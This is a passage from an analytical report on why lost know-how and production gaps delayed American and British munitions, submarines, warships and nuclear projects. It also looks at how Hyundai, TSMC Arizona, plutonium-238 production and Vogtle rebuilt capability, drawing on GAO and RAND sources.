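The PAC-3 MSE is the most advanced of the four weapons, so complexity does not explain the pattern. Regular orders gave the missile's managers a reason to plan redesigns before parts ran out, and led the manufacturer to expand its factory between 2019 and late 2022. Managers of the GMLRS rocket had bought a lifetime supply of a critical chip and had started to bring in a second motor supplier by 2021. Raytheon dealt with the same kinds of problems on Stinger only after the emergency had begun.

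Four missiles are a small sample, and Loidolt did not choose them at random. The Army had also bought the PAC-3 MSE in large numbers because it expected to need more of them, and before the war the manufacturer had already planned to reach 500 a year, so it is hard to separate the effect of steady orders from that of an expansion already under way. Shortages of motors, labour and test equipment held back Javelin even though its production line had stayed open throughout.

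Shells fit this explanation only partly. The Army bought them continuously, and output grew by about 157% in four years, more than for any of the four missiles, though over a longer period. The expansion looks like a failure because the goal was seven times the starting rate. Wilkes-Barre reached its target, so the job was possible, but the Army was trying to enlarge every stage at once. It awarded a contract to design and build a new artillery complex in Iowa only in August 2025, two months before the original deadline (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

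 The contract, worth $635 million, went to a single company without competition, as Mesquite's had.

Ammunition programmes can run late even without a long break in production. The Army's 120 mm tank shell is a new design with no production gap to recover from, but Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* that the contractor delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. Expanding production quickly was also difficult during the Cold War, when the arms industry was much larger. After a mobilisation exercise in 1982, the Pentagon concluded that a six-month surge would produce only a "negligible increase in production". It blamed slow-to-make components, shortages of specialised equipment and subcontractors that were the only source of a part. Mergers and closures after the Cold War made these existing problems worse.

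Stinger production was slow to restart mainly because skills had been lost and parts were missing, and both problems resulted from 18 years without an American order. The Army could have reduced the damage fairly cheaply by buying a small batch every few years, or by stockpiling the sensor's components while someone still made them. It would have had to insist on American-supplied parts for those batches, because production that relied on a customer's old stock had kept the line running without securing its supply of parts.

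For shells, the main causes were too little capacity, trouble with equipment and a risky contract. The low capacity was partly deliberate. Plants able to make 100,000 shells a month would have stood 86% idle at the pre-war rate of orders, and the Army would have had to pay for the empty buildings, maintenance and enough trained people to start the machines. In 2024 the inspector general reviewed 1,272 Army unit reports from the first two years of the expansion and found no unit that lacked 155 mm high-explosive shells for training. Stocks in September 2023 still exceeded the Pentagon's minimum.

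## Why do American and British shipyards struggle to build warships and submarines on time?

American and British shipyards have kept building warships since the end of the Cold War, but they often deliver them years late. At Barrow, the only British yard that builds nuclear submarines, a long gap between designs left too few experienced designers and workers, and the first Astute-class submarine arrived almost five years late. American yards continued to build submarines at a low rate and have struggled to speed up. Inexperienced staff are part of the reason, but the US Navy has also started building ships before finishing their designs, shipyard pay has been low, and some schedules were never realistic.

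### Fewer ships to build

The US Navy's 62 Los Angeles-class attack submarines entered service over about two decades from 1976, or about three a year, according to a 2007 study by RAND. After the Cold War, the Navy built only three of the next class, the Seawolf. It received the first Virginia-class submarine in 2004, and its 2006 shipbuilding plan called for just one a year until 2011. Britain's Royal Navy received the last of its four Trident-carrying Vanguard-class nuclear missile submarines in 1999 and did not receive another new submarine until 2010.

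American yards mass-produced Liberty ships during the Second World War but now build well under 1% of the world's commercial tonnage, while China, South Korea and Japan build most of it. They therefore have little of the commercial work that might have kept them and their suppliers busy between naval orders. In *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, Oakley (2026) notes that such a small commercial industry leaves little spare capacity for government ships. The remaining yards are also specialised, so one that builds destroyers cannot easily take on submarines.

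### The gap before the Astute

Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. RAND, which studied the Astute programme for Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2011, found that most of those who left were craftsmen skilled in building submarines, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. To fill the yard, its owners took on a naval tanker and some amphibious ships, which kept some people at work but were far simpler than a nuclear submarine. The yard then had to divide its remaining designers among the Astute and two other projects.

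The yard never completely stopped building submarines. The ministry signed the contract for the first three Astutes in March 1997, two years before the yard delivered the last Vanguard. The gap in design work was longer, as almost 20 years had passed since the Vanguard was designed.

The ministry expected the Astute to reuse equipment from older submarines, with new designs for only four of its 13 major systems. In the end, ten were new or extensively modified. The navy's requirements called for a much larger boat than first planned, and many firms that had made the older parts had left the business when orders stopped. Finding and approving replacements took more time.

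The ministry also lost know-how, partly by choice. Its experts had played a large part in designing earlier submarines, and about 50 of its staff had been at the Barrow yard during the Vanguard programme. To save money, the government handed responsibility for the design to the main contractor and cut its staff at the yard to four. Officials assumed that skilled staff would move to industry along with the work, but many had already retired or changed careers.

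GEC Marconi, which won the contract, had never designed a submarine. It beat VSEL, the owner of the Barrow yard, whose higher bid allowed for rising prices from suppliers that had made no submarine equipment for years. GEC bought the yard during the competition but agreed to keep the two bidding teams apart. When the yard's staff saw the winning bid, they realised that GEC's team had not understood how hard the job would be. The ministry had chosen a bidder that lacked the know-how to estimate what a submarine would really cost.

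The ministry then bargained the price down to £2.4 billion, below its own estimate. The reserve for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million in GEC's original proposal to £133 million. That was about 5% of the price, when a complex project would normally have at least 10% to 15%.

GEC also based its design team at Farnborough, near London, instead of at the Barrow yard in north-west England. Staff at the two sites did not get on, and the team made little use of the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard, which wasted some of the know-how that had survived.

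### Drawings and pipes

Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings, and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. Much of this tacit knowledge left with the 10,000 people who lost or gave up their jobs. For the Astute, designers switched to three-dimensional computer models, which produced detailed drawings with step-by-step instructions for building and fitting out each section. These drawings might have made up for some of the missing experience, but at first they caused confusion and delay while the workers learnt to follow them and the designers adapted them to the way the yard worked.

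The ministry had expected the software to cut design costs, but it raised them. Few British designers had used it, and a general-purpose program needs extensive changes before it can handle anything as tightly packed as a nuclear submarine.

The contractor began construction with few of the drawings complete because it wanted to keep to the schedule. The contract also tied payments to quantities such as the amount of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed them to earn the payments and had to rip them out when the finished design put them somewhere else. Experienced workers would have had the same incentive, so lost know-how does not explain this rework.

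### American help

By August 2002, the Astute was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. In 2003 the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, a Connecticut company that designs and builds American submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the project, about a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped to produce the detailed drawings and showed the yard how to fit out large sections of the hull before joining them together. One Electric Boat employee eventually became the Astute's project director.

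Unlike the engineers working on Fogbank, the British could learn from people elsewhere who were still doing very similar work and were willing to teach it. Collins's laser builders succeeded by learning from others in the same way, though they needed visits and telephone calls rather than six years of assistance.

Even so, the gap still caused trouble during testing. Barrow had not tested and commissioned a submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for about 17. Three months after the boat's launch in June 2007, an oil pump failure damaged two of its turbine generators. RAND attributes the mishaps of this period to lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who regularly overhauled the navy's submarines, might have prevented some of them, but they worked for a different company and the builders did not involve them.

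The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Astute, the first submarine in its class, in August 2010. In 2009, Britain's National Audit Office had put the boat's delay at 57 months and the increase in the contract's cost at £1.35 billion, or 53%.

### How much of this was due to the gap?

RAND traces most of the programme's lessons to the end of the Cold War and the government spending cuts that followed. It argues that the ministry was wrong to plan as if the gap would make no difference, though not necessarily wrong to allow one, since avoiding a gap also costs money.

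The programme was already more than three years behind in 2002, when it still had few finished drawings. This suggests that the shortage of designers and the poor management of those who remained did more damage than the shortage of welders.

Much of the extra cost had other immediate causes. The ministry added about £430 million to the contract in 2003 and £580 million in 2007. RAND attributes the second increase to inflation and to assumptions about the yard's schedule that proved wrong. The gap may have contributed indirectly, since a project that finished on time would have faced less inflation.

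Figures in RAND's 2007 study allow a comparison with three American classes, whose designers had no gap before they started:

| Class | Growth in design cost | Growth in design schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | 42% | 45% |
| Seawolf (US) | 212% | 107% |
| Virginia (US) | 12% | 12% |
| Astute (UK) | 112% | 84% |

The Seawolf's designers were in constant practice, yet it overran by more than the Astute, so an ambitious submarine design can go badly wrong even without a gap in design work. But the Astute started as a modest step from an existing class, so it should have gone more like the Virginia than the Seawolf. That is some evidence that the gap did serious damage, though four designs are too few to settle the matter.

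Barrow still builds submarines slowly. The ministry approved the purchase of the first parts for the sixth of the seven Astutes in March 2010, and the Royal Navy commissioned that boat, HMS Agamemnon, in September 2025. The yard has delivered a submarine about every three years. If its workers forgot at the 4% a month that Benkard estimated for the TriStar, they would lose about three-quarters of what they had learnt on one boat before they delivered the next. The real loss is probably smaller, because Barrow builds several boats at once and workers can move between them, but they still repeat each job so rarely that they have little chance to improve.

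### Late ships in the United States

Oakley's testimony, given in April 2026, describes delays across the US Navy's main programmes:

| Programme | Position |
|---|---|
| Virginia-class attack submarines | Work proceeding at one a year as of June 2025, against a goal of two |
| Columbia-class missile submarines | First boat at least 18 months late |
| Flight III destroyers | 22 to 58 months late, compared with 8 to 33 months a year earlier |
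| Constellation-class frigates | Work on four of six ships cancelled in November 2025 |

The Navy accepted two Virginias in 2025, and both were more than three years late.

Like the shell factories, the submarine yards had to expand quickly after years of small orders. In 2006, the Navy planned to double its orders for attack submarines from one a year to two in 2012. The same two yards, Electric Boat and Newport News in Virginia, then had to start on the Columbia class, which is much larger and has priority. The two classes share a workforce and space, according to Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes (Willett, 2026, *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*).

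Slow production can also keep itself slow. If submarines followed an 80% learning curve and shipyards lost know-how at a steady rate, building one Virginia-class submarine a year instead of two would eventually raise the labour needed for each by 25%, leaving fewer workers free to build a second.

Since the 2018 fiscal year, the Department of Defense has invested over $10 billion in the two submarine yards and their thousands of suppliers. Its officials told GAO that the total needed would be significantly higher but could not say how much. GAO examined 15 of the most expensive investments and found that the department had recorded the starting position, expected result and progress for only a few. The department's list includes a $700,000 investment whose scope and impact were still "to be determined". The limited improvement so far might therefore mean that money cannot quickly replace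 experience, or that the department spent some of it badly.

### How beginners slow a yard down

Oakley cites officials who say workforce problems have delayed several American programmes, including the Virginia class. One of these problems is high turnover. In March 2025, a senior Navy official told the Senate that 50% to 60% of new workers leave within a year (Gilroy, 2026, *The Navy's Missing Welders Are Stocking Shelves*). At that rate, a yard has to hire 200 to 250 people to have 100 left after a year.

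Beginners work more slowly, and experienced workers have to take time from their own work to teach them and check what they do. Suppose a yard with 100 experienced workers hires 50 beginners who work at half speed, and each beginner takes up a fifth of an experienced worker's time. The beginners add as much output as 25 experienced workers, but teaching them takes up the time of ten, so the workforce grows by half while output grows by only 15%. If correcting the beginners' mistakes takes up the time of ten more experienced workers, output grows by only 5%.

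These numbers are invented, but they show why high turnover is so harmful. A yard recovers the cost of training beginners only if they stay long enough to become useful. According to RAND's 2007 study, production skills take around three to four years to mature, so a worker who leaves after eight months has probably cost the yard more than he contributed.

Mistakes also take longer to fix the later someone finds them. If an inspector rejects a weld on the day it is made, the welder can redo it. If someone finds the fault a year later, workers may have to remove the pipes, cables and machinery installed in front of it since then, repair the weld, put everything back and repeat the tests. Meanwhile, anyone due to work in that compartment has to wait.

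Oakley's clearest example of rework is the Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter. Its first builder, Eastern Shipbuilding, had never built anything as complex or worked for the federal government. GAO found that the company's inexperience and an unstable design led to significant rework, and the first ship fell more than five years behind schedule. The Coast Guard cancelled two of the first four ships, and the company suspended work on the other two. GAO does not separate the effects of inexperience and the changing design, which would be hard to do because an experienced builder might have noticed earlier that the design was not ready.

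Even an experienced shipyard can make basic mistakes. The builder of another Coast Guard ship, the National Security Cutter, was building the eleventh and last of the class when inspectors found widespread corrosion in the steel plates. Programme officials said the company had failed to protect the steel before using it. Repairs would have cost up to $117 million and contributed to a delay of over four years, so the Coast Guard and the builder agreed to stop work.

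### Paying designers to wait

In the mid-2000s, the United States risked repeating Britain's experience. Design work on the Virginia class was ending, and for the first time since the invention of the nuclear submarine, the Navy had no new submarine to design. It asked RAND whether to keep some designers on during the gap or let them go and rebuild the team later. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) concluded that keeping some designers on would be cheaper.

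RAND assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and need 15 years and 35 million hours of work, about the same as the Virginia. Its model simulated how each yard's staff would change as people retired, resigned, lost their jobs or joined, and how quickly recruits would become proficient. Whenever the staff could not complete the planned work, the model delayed the project and added 1% to the cost for every 1% of delay.

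| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard lets its designers go | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Saving compared with letting them go | 10% | 36% |

Keeping a total design workforce of 800 at Electric Boat would have saved about $600 million, and the yard would have had other work for at least 400 of them. Keeping more than about 1,400 would have cost more than letting the designers go. Newport News stood to lose more from a gap in design work because it would finish designing a new aircraft carrier in about 2015, leaving a smaller team to rebuild from.

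RAND preferred to start the next submarine design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, which would give the designers real work. Designers who are simply kept on the payroll still need something to practise on, and RAND doubted that updating the Virginia class or drawing submarines nobody would build could fully replace a new design. Labour for the 20-year plan would cost 17% less than for the best 15-year plan at Electric Boat, and 22% less at Newport News, but some of the technology might be out of date when the first boat went to sea.

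The yards supplied the data on hiring, training and productivity, and they would have received the money, so they had a reason to make a gap look expensive. RAND also assumed that designers who support existing submarines could not help train new recruits, which makes rebuilding look harder. Other assumptions understate the cost of a gap. RAND assumed that cost grows in step with delay, which fits the Ohio and the Virginia but not the Seawolf, whose design cost grew about twice as much as its schedule. It also assumed that a yard could always rebuild its team, however few people were left. The case for keeping some designers is therefore fairly strong, but the exact savings estimates are not reliable.

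The study's figures apply only to designers. Some design specialities can take decades to learn, much longer than welding or pipefitting, but each new submarine is different, so less of a designer's experience carries over. A yard can keep its designers through a gap and still lose its welders. An earlier RAND study of submarine construction found that a gap of a few years would raise costs by billions of dollars.

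### Starting before the design is finished

The Constellation frigate program failed more because the Navy started building before the design was finished than because know-how had been lost. The Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before completing the basic and functional design, which settles the ship's structure and how its systems work. In September 2025, more than three years after construction began, the functional design was still only 87% complete. Two months later the Navy cancelled four of the ships, and in April 2026 it was still deciding whether and how to use the other two.

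Even a skilled welder can't build correctly from a drawing that will change. Commercial shipbuilders avoid this problem by finishing the design first. GAO found that they usually design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of the contract, while the Navy commonly needs more than a decade for a new ship. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a warship is harder to design than a tanker. But RAND drew the same lesson from the Astute, and suggested completing about 80% of the computer model before construction starts.

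An unfinished design can result from lost know-how. The Astute's drawings were late partly because so many British submarine designers had gone. Work on the Coast Guard's Polar Security Cutter also started without a complete design, and the first ship is nine years late. Officials attributed the slow design mainly to the builder's inexperience with heavy icebreakers, the ship's complexity, significant changes to the original design and the pandemic.

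The US Navy plans to adapt an existing design for its next frigate, with minimal changes. The Constellation also began as an adaptation of an existing design, a European frigate, so the plan will help only if the Navy keeps the changes small.

Unfinished designs can explain delays to the first ship of a class much better than delays to later ones. Willett's figures imply that the Navy already has 26 of a planned 70 Virginias, so the basic design should no longer be causing delays. Gaucher thinks that continual changes have caused trouble, however, and has ordered "pencils down" on the Virginia. Changes must be needed for safety or critical operational reasons and have his personal approval, though yard staff can still make small adjustments such as moving a pipe hanger.

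### Pay, schedules and orders

Shipyard representatives told GAO that low wages make it hard to hire and keep skilled workers. Navy officials added that new workers leave for jobs that pay about the same and are less physically demanding. If low pay is the cause, the yards lack experienced workers because they paid too little to keep them, and higher pay would be the remedy.

The Navy has paid for higher shipyard wages to ease the shortage of workers. According to Gilroy, an entry-level welder at Newport News now starts at about $57,000 a year, while the typical American cashier earns about $33,000. The Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan credits the increases with getting both submarine yards to their required hiring rate for 2025 and with cutting attrition by 2% to 5%. Higher pay filled vacancies quickly, but a worker hired in 2025 will not be fully skilled until about 2028 or 2029, so raising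 wages does not quickly fix the shortage even if low wages caused it.

Some of the gains also come at other yards' expense. In April 2025, Huntington Ingalls Industries, which owns Newport News, announced that it would hire fewer beginners and pay more for experienced workers. That makes sense for a company with submarines to finish, but it leaves other employers to train those workers. Representatives of one yard that builds Coast Guard ships told GAO that the yard lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby yard that had raised its pay with the Navy's help.

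Unrealistic schedules make the delays look worse than they are. A yard can work as fast as a competent builder would and still be late if the Navy promised the ship too soon. GAO found that the Navy's 2025 shipbuilding plan assumed the yards would clear their backlog and deliver future ships on time and within budget, which they had not done in the past. The 11 most recent first-of-class ships cost at least $8 billion more than planned. The dates for destroyers moved so much between GAO's last two testimonies that either the yards slowed down badly or the revised dates were as optimistic as the original ones. But optimistic schedules cannot explain why the yards building Virginia-class submarines were doing only one submarine's worth of work a year.

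The Navy also changes its plans. It cut its order for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that came before the Constellation, by more than 20 ships and retired seven early. Together, the two programmes have cost over $20 billion without providing the ships the fleet needs. Builders and suppliers have less reason to train people and buy machines for a class that may end early, and each cancellation could create another production gap. Unstable orders therefore partly explain the loss of know-how, as they did for Stinger.

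Inexperience explains the Virginia's delays better than an unfinished design or an optimistic schedule does, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. Late parts, cramped yards and competing work on the Columbia would slow down even a fully skilled workforce. The Navy's decision to start building the Constellation before finishing its design is enough to explain most of that program's failure.

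### Recent progress

The Navy has started to place larger orders. In July 2026 it awarded contracts worth $76.6 billion for five Columbia-class and nine Virginia-class submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). Orders this large should make it less risky for suppliers to hire and train workers.

Gossrow (2026) reports in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* that by November 2026 the yards were about to finish two more Virginia-class submarines. If both arrive within two months, as planned, the Navy will have received four in 14 months. That is faster than two a year, but it may not mean the yards have reached that pace, because late submarines can arrive close together. The 40% in the title refers to delays in submarine maintenance, not construction.

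Gossrow also reports that the hours worked on submarine construction rose from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. This is better evidence that the yards are expanding, but if many of the additional workers are beginners, finished work will have grown by less than the roughly 30% increase in hours.

The Navy is also moving work out of the two main yards. Gaucher wants other companies to build and fit out more of the large sections, so that Electric Boat and Newport News can focus on assembly and testing. This would ease the shortage of space and let the yards recruit from a wider area. But Oakley warns that many suppliers have the same problems with staff and buildings, and a section that arrives with faults could create more rework at the yard.

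Gaucher aims to deliver the first Columbia in 2028, one Columbia a year by 2030 and two Virginias a year by 2031. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told Congress in May 2026 that he expected the yards to reach the full rate in about 2032. That would be some 20 years after the Navy had planned to start ordering two attack submarines a year.

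## Where has missing or abandoned production been rebuilt, and what made it work?

Some producers have built up missing know-how quickly. Hyundai, a South Korean construction company that had never built a ship, completed a shipyard and two supertankers in 27 months. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started production at an advanced plant in Arizona a little under four years after construction began. Both could learn from people who were making the same product at the time. Two American nuclear projects went more slowly. The Department of Energy resumed production of plutonium-238, a fuel for spacecraft, in 2015, but eight years later it was still working towards its annual goal. The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia entered service about seven years late.

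Strictly speaking, only the plutonium project was a restart. Hyundai and TSMC were making products new to their sites, and Vogtle's builders used a new reactor design in an industry that had almost stopped building reactors. But a producer that has lost its workers, tools and suppliers faces much the same task as a newcomer, so all four cases help show how quickly people can build know-how.

### Hyundai's first tankers

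Before 1972, the largest ship built in Korea could carry 17,000 tons, and the country had less than 1% of the world shipbuilding market, according to MarineLink. Chung Ju-yung, Hyundai's founder, proposed to start with tankers that could carry 260,000 tons and to build them on a beach that did not yet have a shipyard.

Chung needed foreign money and a customer. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries' own history, *Our Heritage*, says that he won over the chairman of A&P Appledore, a British shipyard consultancy, by showing him a 500-won banknote with a picture of a historic Korean warship, and that Barclays Bank then approved a loan. Chung also showed a plan of the beach to George Livanos, a Greek shipowner, who ordered two tankers. They reportedly cost about $31 million each.

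Hyundai broke ground in March 1972 and built the yard and the two tankers at the same time. In June 1974 it held one ceremony to mark the yard's completion and name both ships. It delivered the first, the Atlantic Baron, before the end of the year.

Hyundai got its know-how from abroad. Scott Lithgow, a shipbuilder on the Clyde in Scotland, was building tankers of the same type and size as Hyundai's. It supplied drawings and helped Hyundai learn its methods. Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan trained Hyundai's staff under a technical agreement and shared its knowledge of yard construction and ship design. Hyundai also hired experienced technicians from other countries, and by late 1975 it had trained 3,636 technicians of its own.

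Hyundai therefore bought both explicit knowledge and the chance to acquire tacit knowledge. If its engineers could not follow a drawing, they could ask someone who was building the same ship, as the laser laboratories did when they telephoned each other. The simplicity of a tanker also helped, and the same approach would probably not have produced a nuclear submarine in 27 months. A tanker is much simpler than a warship, much of the work is cutting and welding steel, and Hyundai already knew how to run large construction projects.

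The new yard almost ran out of customers. The 1973 oil crisis wrecked the tanker market, and buyers backed out of some orders. Hyundai set up a shipping company to operate the tankers they left behind, and the Korean government helped by steering oil imports towards Korean ships. This gave the yard time to find other work. Within ten years of its first delivery it had delivered 231 vessels, which gave its new workers plenty of practice. In November 2025, HD Hyundai, the group that now owns the yard, celebrated its 5,000th ship (Schuler, 2025, *HD Hyundai Celebrates 5,000th Vessel*).

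### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. In May 2020 it announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix, Arizona, and by March 2025 it had raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion. The United States still made advanced chips, and Intel had run plants near Phoenix for decades. But TSMC's manufacturing had overtaken Intel's, and American companies such as Apple and Nvidia depended on TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

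Early in the project, TSMC could not find enough skilled workers to install its equipment, and there were disputes over safety and management, as Fortune (2024) reported. The company postponed full production at the first plant from 2024 to 2025, and at the second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. TSMC already knew how to run a chip plant but lacked people who could fit one out. Inexperience in construction had also delayed the Fogbank plant.

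TSMC responded by bringing several hundred experienced workers from Taiwan to help install the machines, which angered American building unions until the two sides reached an agreement in late 2023. It also sent American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to train in a working plant. In 2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. The teachers and trainees worked for the same company, so unlike the competing laboratories that Collins studied, they had no commercial reason to withhold knowledge from each other.

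Yield, the share of chips that work, is a good test of whether know-how has been transferred. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said that yield in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC would not comment on the figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. The plant was still making trial batches, so the result was weak evidence of how it would perform in mass production. A blog post from May 2026, Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses*, gives a yield of around 92%, again a few points ahead of Taiwan.

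Neither report is strong evidence for the exact figure, and TSMC has a reason to reassure its customers. Apple's purchases are more convincing, because Apple would be unlikely to order more chips from the plant if many of them failed. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* says that Apple received tens of millions of chips from the plant in 2025 and announced plans to buy more than 100 million in 2026.

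TSMC's first Arizona plant was probably making between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers a month in 2026, though estimates differ widely. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes hundreds of chips.) According to *TSMC Arizona*, production began in early 2025 at 10,000 wafers a month, with a plan to reach 30,000. Borecraft claims 90,000 to 100,000 a month, which is almost certainly wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* gives 100,000 as the long-term plan for the whole six-plant site. Its later survey, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, lists the second plant as still receiving its equipment and the next two as under construction. TrendForce (2025) reports that the first plant has about half the capacity of Intel's newest Arizona plant, so TSMC's operation there is still smaller than Intel's.

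Chips from Arizona also cost more. Borecraft quotes Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, as saying the difference is 5% to 20%, and mentions other estimates of up to 30%. Customers pay the extra partly because they want a supply that a conflict over Taiwan would not cut off.

TSMC's Arizona plant copied a process that the company had already run in Taiwan for several years. TSMC still develops its newest processes in Taiwan, so the American staff know how to make today's chips but depend on their Taiwanese colleagues for the next generation.

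### Plutonium-238 for spacecraft

NASA uses the heat from plutonium-238 to power spacecraft where solar panels would not work. The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina made about 300 kg of it over 28 years, or nearly 11 kg a year, according to *History of Pu-238 Production Restart Efforts at Idaho National Laboratory* (Zillmer, Parkison and colleagues, 2024). Production relied on reactors and by-products from the much larger nuclear weapons programme, so it ended in 1988 when that programme shrank.

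The United States then bought Russian plutonium from 1992 until 2009. By 2009, NASA was delaying some missions and ruling out plutonium power for others because its supply was running short. In 2011, the Department of Energy started a NASA-funded project to resume production, with a goal of 1.5 kg a year, about a seventh of the old rate.

Nobody was running a production line that the department's engineers could visit, so they avoided anything new where they could. The planners chose the option with the lowest cost and risk, which used existing reactors and laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho and technology that earlier producers had proved. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which led the work, already made another isotope by similar methods and based much of its early safety analysis on that experience. Its staff began with very small quantities and increased them in stages.

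Oak Ridge produced its first 50 grams of plutonium-238 in 2015. GAO's *Space Exploration* (2017) reports that samples from that batch contained impurities and failed NASA's specification. Samples from a second batch passed in October 2016. The failure did little harm because the Department of Energy could blend the new material with older stock. It still had about 35 kg set aside for NASA, although only about half of that met the specification unblended.

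It took much longer to produce useful quantities:

| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| 2011 to September 2017 | About 100 grams in total |
| 2018 to 2021 | 0.77 kg, against a plan of 1.5 kg |
| June 2023 | One shipment of 550 grams |
| 2026 | Target date for 1.5 kg a year |

The Department of Energy said the 2023 shipment was about ten times as large as any before it, and an engineer told Oak Ridge National Laboratory, "This is no longer an experiment." But the target date for producing 1.5 kg a year had slipped. The department's first study looked for a way to reach that rate by 2018. In 2010 its goal was 2023 at the earliest, and by 2017 it expected 2025 or 2026. *NASA’s Radioisotope Power Systems Program Status Update and Focus on Commercialization* (Sandifer, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) still gave 2026. For security reasons, the department limits what it tells even NASA about production,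 so outsiders cannot easily follow progress.

Lost know-how caused some of the delay. In 2017 the staff had not yet perfected one processing stage, and officials told GAO that it could take two years to train someone to use the specialised equipment. But Oak Ridge also had only enough staff to process one batch at a time, and it wanted another $3 million to $4 million a year to reach even its interim goal. The reactors had other users too. Planners had expected 2 kg a year from the Oak Ridge reactor, then cut the forecast to about 600 grams to avoid disrupting other work. They postponed use of the Idaho reactor until after a long maintenance shutdown.

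NASA initially funded plutonium-238 production in short segments, which let officials put off the harder problems. In 2017, NASA and the Department of Energy switched to steady production, whether or not a particular mission needed the material, partly to keep the workforce stable. By 2023, NASA was budgeting an average of $102.8 million a year for the department's production and related work, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Radioisotope Power Systems Program* (2023).

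Even the full rate may be too low. The inspector general calculated that the department could make about 187 fuel capsules by 2033, but the missions that scientists had recommended would need 288. NASA is also expanding its use of this kind of power, according to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026).

The same programme includes a second restart, which has gone worse. NASA wants to reproduce, as closely as possible, the generator that powered its Cassini and New Horizons spacecraft. The company that made a key component, which turns heat into electricity, has gone out of business, and the new subcontractors had never worked with the technology. The inspector general saw a high risk that they would fail to re-establish the production line. In 2023 NASA planned to have the generator qualified by 2028, but Sandifer and colleagues give 2030 for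 the first unit. As a precaution, the department is refurbishing a spare generator left over from Cassini. Both restarts have the same customer and managers, so the missing supplier may well explain why this one looks riskier.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

When Georgia Power and its partners began work on two reactors at Vogtle, American companies had not started and finished a new one since the 1970s. They chose the AP1000, a new design by the American company Westinghouse. They expected to pay about $14 billion and the reactors to be running in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion.

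Lost know-how was one reason the AP1000 reactors took longer to build than planned. Factories were supposed to speed up construction by making large sections in advance, but a new factory in Louisiana delivered many of these late or with faults. Few American managers or craftsmen had ever worked on a reactor under construction, and workers had to redo much of what they built, including electrical cabling at Unit 3. But Westinghouse had also not finished the detailed design when construction started, a mistake the US Navy later made with the Constellation frigate.

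In March 2017 the losses drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy. Georgia Power's sister company took over the project and hired Bechtel, a large construction firm, to manage the building work. V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, had two identical reactors at a similar stage, and its owners abandoned them that July after spending about $9 billion. The owners of the Georgia project continued because regulators allowed them to recover most of their costs from electricity customers and the federal government guaranteed up to $12 billion in loans.

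Unit 4 went much better in the final stages:

| Stage | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test before loading fuel | About 3 months | About 6 weeks |
| From the end of that test to loading fuel | About 15 months | Under 4 months |
| From first nuclear reaction to commercial service | About 5 months | About 2.5 months |

American energy officials have estimated that the second reactor cost 20% to 30% less than the first. Wright's learning curve would predict a saving of 20%. The estimate is rough because the reactors shared a site, a workforce and many overheads, and accountants could divide the shared costs in different ways.

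Both reactors, however, took almost ten and a half years from first concrete. Construction of Unit 4 began only eight months after Unit 3, so the early troubles delayed both, and managers moved workers from Unit 4 to Unit 3 when Unit 3 fell behind. A builder can learn the most from a pair of reactors if the gap between them is long enough to apply the lessons of the first, but not so long that the workers leave.

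The next American reactors may come too late to employ many of the thousands of people who built Vogtle, most of whom had left the site by 2024. In October 2026 World Nuclear News reported that the United States and South Korea were targeting six AP1000s and two reactors of a Korean design. The builders will have a finished design whenever they start, but the longer the delay, the fewer Vogtle veterans they will be able to hire.

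### Four conditions compared

| | Living teacher | Assured demand | Existing suppliers | Room for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | Yes, in Britain and Japan | Two orders, then government help | Mostly abroad | Some, with state backing |
| TSMC Arizona | Yes, its own staff | Yes, from Apple and others | Yes, but few skilled installers | Yes, it could absorb years of losses |
| Plutonium-238 | No current producer | Yes, from NASA | Existing government laboratories and reactors | Yes, old stock remained |
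| Vogtle | Only partly | Yes, from Georgia's electricity customers | Many were new to the work | Yes, but at great expense |

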